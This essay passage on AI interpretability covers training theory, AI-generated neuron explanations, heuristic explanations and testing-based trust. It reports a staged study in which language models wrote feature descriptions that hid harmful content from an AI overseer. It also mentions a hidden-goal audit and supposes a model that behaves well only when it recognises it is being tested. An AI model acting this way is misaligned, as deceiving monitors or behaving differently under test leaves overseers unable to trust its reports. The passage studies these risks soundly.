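What the models learned from matters more to whether people can understand AI than which of these tests is best. The models may have similar internal structures because they all learned from photographs and texts made by people. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical objection that such similarity does not show that two models have grasped the same reality. A network that learned mostly from its own experiments might be much less familiar to people.

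The agreement on broad categories helps explain why researchers so often find neurons with sensible labels in today's models. But two models that both recognise cars can differ in the details, and an error in those details is easy to miss when the label looks right.

### A physics of training

Physicists can relate a gas's pressure, volume and temperature by a simple law without tracking every molecule. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a similar kind of theory is emerging for neural networks, and calls it "learning mechanics".

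Their examples include scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size, its data and the computing used to train it. A well-known 2020 study from OpenAI found that, with enough data and computing, a language model's error followed this rule:

error = constant × (number of weights)^−0.076

Increasing a model's number of weights tenfold multiplies its error by about 0.84. Power laws like this have held over a huge range of model sizes, but nobody can reliably work out the exponent in advance.

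Another law concerns how sharply the error curves as the weights change. Take a single weight w, with its best value at zero and an error of ½ × s × w², where s is the curvature. One step of gradient descent gives:

new w = (1 − step size × s) × w

With a step size of 0.05 and a curvature of 30, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so w jumps from one side of zero to the other but gets closer to it. With a curvature of 50, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so it moves further from zero. w approaches zero only if the curvature is below a limit equal to 2 divided by the step size, which is 40 in this case. In experiments on several kinds of real network, the curvature rose during training until it reached about this limit, then stayed there. Theorists understand fairly well why it stops rising, but not why it rises.

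Some of this is already useful. For example, engineers can find a good step size on a small model and use it for a much larger one, if they scale the network's other settings correctly.

Lillicrap and Kording had warned against comparisons with gases, since each cell in a brain, unlike an atom in a gas, may be unique. This objection largely doesn't apply to Simon and colleagues, because they want to describe training and its overall results, not everything a particular network has learned. Lillicrap and Kording recommended a similar approach. A theory with this aim could predict a model's average error very accurately without showing whether the model would help a thief steal passwords.

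Simon and colleagues accept this. They compare their own subject to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's character and goals to psychology, and they expect people to need all three. They also answer the objection that AI will understand itself before we do. In April 2026, they thought breakthroughs would more likely come from human scientists working with AI than from AI alone. This part of their answer now looks weaker, because by October models were finding important proofs with no human input. They also say that people will have to oversee AI to some extent and that a theory people can follow would help, which holds whoever discovers the theory.

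### Having AI explain AI

AI systems already do much of the routine work of explaining networks. In the OpenAI project of 2023 that Cammarata started, GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2. It read passages marked with a neuron's activity at each word and wrote a short description. Another copy of GPT-4 saw only the description and predicted the neuron's activity on other text. The score depended on how well the predicted and actual activity rose and fell together. Suppose that GPT-4 has to choose between two descriptions of the same neuron:

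| Word | Actual activity | Predicted from "months" | Predicted from "words for dates" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| May | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| snow | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| June | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The correlation between predicted and actual values is 0.99 for "months" and 0.50 for "words for dates", so "months" is the better description. Only a little over 1,000 of the real neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Later descriptions have done much better on other tests, as in Goodfire's work on Qwen.

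AI agents can also carry out whole investigations. In July 2025 Anthropic tested them on the model whose hidden goal three of four human teams had found. A single agent found the goal in 13 per cent of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents found it in 42 per cent. Today's agents are far more capable than those of 2025, so these figures are probably well out of date.

People can see that "months" fits better without understanding GPT-4, because the test compares the description with what the neuron did. But the test covers only some texts, so a description could be right about every passage in it and still omit a rare phrase that matters.

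An AI might also leave something out of an explanation on purpose. In 2025 Simon Lermen and colleagues showed that several language models could write descriptions of a network's features that hid harmful content from an AI overseer. These descriptions scored about as well as honest ones, so a good score does not prove that a description is honest. The experiment was staged and does not show that models do this in ordinary use.

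### Explanations that nobody reads

The Alignment Research Center wants computers to find and check explanations that no person needs to read. Ordinary proofs seem too strict for this, because they must allow for small errors combining in the worst possible way. Its researchers instead study a looser kind of reasoning, in which they assume things are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

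Suppose an alarm fails once in 1,000 nights, and so does its backup. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail on the same night about once in a million nights. If someone then notices that the two share a power supply, which fails once in 10,000 nights, the estimate rises to slightly more than one in 10,000. They can make this estimate without waiting for both alarms to fail. An explanation of a neural network would contain an enormous number of connections like the shared power supply, and a program would use them to estimate how often the network does something harmful.

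The center also hopes to detect when a model behaves normally for an abnormal reason. For example, a model might watch a vault through a camera and report each night that a diamond is safe. During training, it reports this because the diamond is there. If a thief later took the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, the model would make the same report. But the explanation that covered the training examples might no longer account for the report, and a program could then raise the alarm. This is still a long way off, since the center cannot yet fully explain even a network with 432 weights.

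Some philosophers would say that an explanation nobody reads does not give anyone understanding. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, applies the philosopher Henk de Regt's test, by which scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its typical consequences without doing the exact calculation. With a simple model of a nerve cell in the visual system, they can tell at once that more light in the right place will make the cell more active. Neural networks predict the activity of such cells better, but scientists cannot recognise their typical consequences without calculating them. Chirimuuta concludes that in this kind of research, scientists have sacrificed understanding for better prediction.

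Not all philosophers agree that opacity is the main obstacle to understanding when people use a model to learn about something else. Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle is a lack of evidence linking the model to the world. The paper discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard and a coin moves if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated, although a coin can stay put without being in the majority. Someone can learn from this without knowing how a computer runs the program, but they need evidence that real people move house for similar reasons, and for years there was none.

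If people had good evidence that an explanation of a network was accurate, they could use it without reading it to learn something true about the network, such as how often it fails. That would help them predict its behavior, but they still could not say what any part does or why the parts work together, so it would be a stretch to say they understood the network.

The explanation may itself come from an AI that nobody understands. If it is a formal proof, this does not matter, because a small program that people do understand can check every step. The explanation in the alarm example cannot be checked this way. If the AI left out the shared power supply, the danger would look about a hundred times smaller than it is, yet every remaining step would still be reasonable. People could ask a second AI to search for omissions, but then they would have to decide how far to trust that one.

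### How much understanding trust requires

In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a mathematician who works on genomics, point out that people trust each other without examining the roughly 100 trillion connections in a human brain. We ask other people for reasons, challenge them, and notice when they contradict what they said yesterday. Their reasons are often stories they made up afterwards without realising it, rather like Haiku's account of carrying the one, but we can still test whether they behave consistently. Chater and Myers recommend questioning AI systems in the same way, continuously and not only before release. They warn that a capable system could pass all these checks and still be unreliable, or even be trying to deceive us.

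On this view, prediction and control are enough. For many purposes that is right, and a little arithmetic shows how far it goes. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a useful rule:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, one can be fairly confident that a system fails less than 3 times in 10,000 uses. If people use it a million times a day, that still allows up to 300 failures a day. This is acceptable for recommending films, but showing that a disastrous mistake happens less than once in a billion uses would require about three billion tests without a failure.

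The rule also assumes that future requests resemble the tests. A model that recognises when it is being tested breaks this assumption, whatever the testers do. The comparison with people is weaker here too, because other people are built much like us, so we have some idea of how they will react to something new. A dishonest employee can also only be in one place at a time, while copies of one AI model may be working in millions of places, all with the same fault.

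Limiting what a network can do reduces how much of it people need to understand. A program with no connection to the internet cannot send an email, whatever its weights are, so its owners only need to understand the barrier. This works less well when a system has to act freely to be useful and nobody can easily check whether it did the right thing, as when it negotiates a contract or runs part of a company.

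In those cases, people most need to be able to predict what a system will do and to change it. Describing the parts and explaining their arrangement matter mainly because that is how people usually predict what will happen in untried conditions, as the physics teacher could with the old television. There is at least one exception. Amodei points out that opacity also makes it harder to judge whether AI systems are sentient and might deserve rights, which nobody could settle just by learning to control them.

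Even predicting a model's behaviour may not require explaining everything about it. Suppose that two models behave perfectly in every test, one because it has goals it would keep anywhere and the other because it recognises that it is being tested. Someone who could reliably tell them apart by examining their internals would know something important about how each will behave after release, even if they couldn't explain other things the models do, such as adding two numbers.
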